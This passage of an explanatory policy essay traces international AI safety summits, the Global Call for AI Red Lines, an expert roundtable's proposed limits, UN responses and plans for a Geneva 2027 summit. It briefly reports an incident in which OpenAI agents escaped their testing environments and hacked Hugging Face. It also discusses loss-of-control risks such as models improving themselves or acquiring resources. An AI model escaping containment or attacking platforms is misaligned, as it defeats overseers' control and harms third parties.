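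Britain hosted or co-hosted the two summits with the stronger texts. They were also the two smallest and the two earliest, and Joe Biden was the American president during both. By the time of Paris and New Delhi, Donald Trump was in office, many more countries were taking part, and the hosts wanted to talk about opportunity. The host, the size, the date and American policy could therefore each explain why the later texts were weaker. Even if size made no difference, the two strongest texts would come from the two smallest summits one time in six by chance.

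Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council thinks the host matters most. Before the New Delhi summit, she repeated her judgement on Paris that a summit's success depends on "the commitment, resources, and priorities of the host". India's summit then went much as she would have predicted. But Britain was as committed a host as the scientists could reasonably have hoped for, and its summit did not agree a limit either.

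Bletchley still did not fully test whether this kind of summit can agree a limit, because the scientists had no list of red lines in November 2023. By the Seoul summit, their list was only ten weeks old. No host that cares about extreme risks has yet had both a specific list and a full year to negotiate over it.

Signatures from both the United States and China are also a poor guide to a text's strength. Both countries endorsed the Bletchley text, which warns of catastrophic harm, and the New Delhi text, which mentions no such danger. They have never both endorsed a summit plan to work on limits, because China did not sign the one from Seoul.

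### Do more signatories mean a weaker text?

A limit is harder to agree when more countries must accept it. Suppose a host wants every country to sign, and each country independently has a 2 per cent chance of refusing a sentence about thresholds. The chance that all of them accept it is about 58 per cent with 27 countries and about 17 per cent with 89. Real negotiations differ from this calculation because an objection from the United States can outweigh many others, and a host can publish a text without the countries that refuse it, as France did.

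The Seoul summit comes closest to a controlled comparison of smaller and larger groups. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration on the first day. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further by planning to work on thresholds, though the hosts may have meant the leaders' text to be more general.

Larger groups have also agreed to binding rules elsewhere. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador who is helping to prepare the next summit, recalls in *From New Delhi to Geneva* (2026) that he led negotiations among 55 countries on the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention is a treaty, unlike any summit declaration, but it leaves each country a good deal of room in how to apply its principles. It had not yet entered into force when Schneider spoke in February 2026.

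More signatories probably do make precise wording harder to agree. In New Delhi, the search for signatures seems to have changed some of the vocabulary. But the number of signatories alone cannot explain why the summits produced no limits. The convention's negotiators also had a permanent organisation to keep the work going, which the summits lack.

### What happened to work that nobody owned

The summits at Bletchley and Seoul left four main pieces of work for later.

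| Task | Who was responsible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific review of AI (Bletchley) | Yoshua Bengio, with writers and an advisory panel | An edition in time for each later summit |
| More talks on eight "more ambitious policies" (Bletchley) | Nobody | Thresholds returned in Seoul, but without the gates |
| Company safety frameworks (Seoul) | Each of the 16 companies | Ten had published one, or a draft, by about the time of the Paris summit |
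| Government proposals for thresholds (Seoul) | Nobody | None in the Paris declaration, and no new date |

The two Seoul tasks make the best comparison because they began in the same week and had the same deadline. Each company knew which document it was due to publish, and outsiders could name the companies that had not done so. The ministers had not decided who would write their proposals or who would receive them, so no particular government was late when the deadline passed in February 2025.

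Many people wanted the work to continue, including CFG and the experts who discussed thresholds in Paris. But nobody had asked the experts to put a draft before ministers, and the OECD post about their session ends by inviting anyone working on the open questions to get in touch.

Companies, by contrast, have a permanent body for this work, the Frontier Model Forum. Chris Meserole of the Forum writes in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that it consults its member companies to identify thresholds of unacceptable risk.

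Naming an owner would not have guaranteed an agreement, because 27 governments would have had to accept the same threshold. A company can publish a framework alone, and scientists can report that they disagree. But an owner would probably have produced a draft, and governments would then have had to accept it, reject it or openly ask for more time.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Seven months after the Paris summit, many of the scientists behind the earlier statements joined a wider campaign at the United Nations. On 22 September 2025, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a high-level UN meeting. Its organisers were The Future Society, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley and the French Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The first signatories included more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations, according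 to the organisers' press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025).

The Global Call for AI Red Lines website now lists more than 300 people and 90 organisations as signatories, but no governments. The people include 11 former heads of state and ministers, 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes, all four conveners of the scientists' dialogues, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The organisations include Z.ai, the Chinese developer that has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

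The signatories want governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers do not endorse particular limits, which they leave to scientists and diplomats, but they offer examples. Some are similar to those on the Beijing list, such as a ban on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Others restrict how people use AI, including for mass surveillance and impersonating humans.

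The campaign's example on cyberattacks is milder than the Beijing red line, which forbids AI systems from being able to carry them out. The campaign suggests prohibiting the "uncontrolled release" of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, so a developer could still build such an agent and give it to selected users.

Leaving the list open made the call easier to sign, but it gave governments 15 months to both choose the limits and enforce them. The organisers' own timetable was slower. They suggested that states endorse some initial red lines in New Delhi, and that a UN meeting in Geneva define a fuller set in July 2026. By the end of 2026, either a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers would allow treaty negotiations to begin. Even if every step had gone to plan, enforcement would have been years away, so the deadline is better understood as a way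 to create urgency.

The proposal would face a more basic difficulty in any forum. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article supporting the call on the OECD's AI policy site, puts the burden of proof on developers, as the scientists did. It considers whether the developers of many current language models could prove that their systems will not cross a red line, and concludes that "probably they cannot". Nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough to prove this, and users keep finding ways around safeguards. A government that signed such a red line and applied it strictly might have to take popular products off the market.

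The article compares this with nuclear power, where regulators set a very low acceptable probability of failure and operators must work out how to meet it. The comparison is fair, but it shows how much governments would be agreeing to.

The article also suggests a more manageable way to define a limit. Policymakers would first identify which behaviour is clearly acceptable and which is clearly not, then narrow the grey area case by case. On the hypothetical biology test, governments might quickly agree that a score of 20 is harmless and 95 is intolerable, then give experts a year to work on the scores in between. A summit could plausibly agree on the clear cases.

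### The Athens Roundtable session

The campaign's organisers tried to make the red lines more specific at the seventh Athens Roundtable, part of a series of meetings on AI and the rule of law, in London on 4 December 2025. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), 76 experts from 16 countries took part in a closed session on red lines. They included people from national AI safety institutes, frontier AI companies, the OECD and UNESCO.

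Participants identified seven areas of unacceptable risk:

- large-scale manipulation and harm to children
- loss of control
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- offensive cyber capabilities
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

Some of the proposed limits were much more concrete than the Beijing red lines. One would ban systems that update their own weights in real time without human involvement. Another would deny advanced models access to large financial or cloud computing services, to stop them acquiring resources for their own ends. An inspector could more easily check whether a model has a cloud account than whether it seeks power "unduly".

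Participants also saw weaknesses in these ideas. A capable model might persuade people to obtain resources for it. Developers already use AI to improve AI, so any cut-off for self-improvement would look arbitrary. Many participants warned that red lines would be purely symbolic without a technical way to verify compliance. The Future Society notes that the proposals had notable support but not full consensus.

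The experts broadly agreed that advocates should not wait for a universal treaty. Governments could start by writing red lines into public purchasing rules, financing conditions and sector regulations, and drafting model laws for other countries to adapt. One proposal would have governments set the acceptable level of risk and license independent certifiers to check that models meet it. Unlike the Seoul arrangement, this would not let companies choose the threshold.

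The experts saw summits as promising places to launch narrow red lines, because governments can agree on shared expectations there before resolving every technical and legal question. But they thought any universal limit on loss of control would first need coordination between the United States and China.

### How governments and UN bodies responded

UN bodies paid much more attention to AI risk in 2026, but the goal of a General Assembly resolution or ministerial statement on red lines by the end of the year does not appear to have been met as of 5 December.

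In August 2025, the month before the campaign began, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The forum's first two meetings were set for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that several thousand people from more than 170 countries attended the Geneva meeting in July. According to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), 180 people attended a separate day of talks at the UN's Geneva headquarters the same week, and the talks included a discussion of red lines.

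The clearest official support came from Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that on 7 September 2026 he called on governments to agree on red lines and set up independent verification of AI safety. He addressed the countries that host AI companies and the countries in those companies' supply chains. Türk can pressure governments but cannot commit them to anything.

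On 23 September, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a ministerial briefing on frontier AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Speakers also mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches at that month's General Assembly debate, up from five speeches four years earlier.

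The campaign may have helped create this interest, but a simpler explanation is an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The UN's scientific panel described the incident just as the General Assembly opened.

The United States still opposed a larger UN role. Michael Kratsios, who had led the American case in New Delhi, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier, he had called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*.

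Yet two days after the Council briefing, the White House announced an agreement with China. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that, after a three-day meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, the two governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold talks on AI in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, neither of which commits them to a limit. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, but both sides described their purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that the dialogue had been launched, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

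The last event on the Athens participants' calendar for 2026 is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December. The United States is the host, which makes a last-minute agreement on red lines very unlikely.

### The next summit

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the summit's theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and lists two priorities: AI for prosperity and progress, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The federal department for the environment, transport, energy and communications is leading the preparations, and Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, is coordinating the work overall.

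Neither that announcement nor the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' more detailed *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) mentions thresholds or red lines. The hosts say they have left the framework open enough to respond to new developments, and they will hold public consultations and preparatory events before the summit. Advocates therefore still have time to get thresholds onto the agenda.

The early signs are mixed. Schneider promised to build on all four previous summits, including Bletchley and Seoul, but said that Switzerland would "only be the facilitators", starting from areas where countries already share a vision. Such a host is unlikely to block a limit that others want, or to push reluctant governments towards one.

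Schneider would govern AI the way countries govern engines. Over 200 years, they have developed thousands of rules for vehicles, machines, roads and drivers, adapted to each use. This approach is sensible for most AI, but it does not fit the Beijing red lines well, because they apply to a system before anyone has decided how to use it. In *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI*, Digital Watch, whose parent organisation is a partner of the Swiss hosts, hopes the summit will move on from "polarised debates about doom or blind acceleration".

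Geneva does have one practical advantage, since the Swiss already know that the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit (Swissinfo, 2026) and could take on unfinished work. Civil society groups have also raised the problem of follow-through. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* describes a workshop where regional groups discussed what would make the 2027 commitments meaningful and hold governments to them.

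### Return to the summits or go elsewhere?

Seoul is the best evidence for going back to the summits. Ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, set a date there for work on capability thresholds, and the UN campaign has apparently not yet won a comparable promise. The summits' lack of legal force may even help, since the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected global governance of AI but endorsed the voluntary declaration in New Delhi.

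The best evidence for seeking limits outside the AI summits is an agreement that the American and Chinese leaders reached separately in 2024. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, they agreed that AI should never make decisions about the use of nuclear weapons and that humans must stay in control. This is a real limit, agreed by the two countries that matter most. But it was unusually easy to agree, since neither government wanted to give AI control of its nuclear weapons and no company had to give up a product. Both countries would have to give up much more to limit what commercial models can do.

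The UN's scientific panel and scheduled next meeting provide continuity, but the UN cannot make its most powerful members agree. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes China building up its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization while the Trump administration favours voluntary measures and rapid adoption. Chatham House and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued for smaller groups partly because of such divisions.

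A limit that binds both American and Chinese developers is therefore more likely to begin in talks between their governments than at a summit. Willing countries could still revive the Seoul work on thresholds at the Geneva summit. Switzerland would need to get them to choose who will write the proposals, perhaps the international network of AI safety institutes, and to set a deadline for a draft before the 2028 summit.
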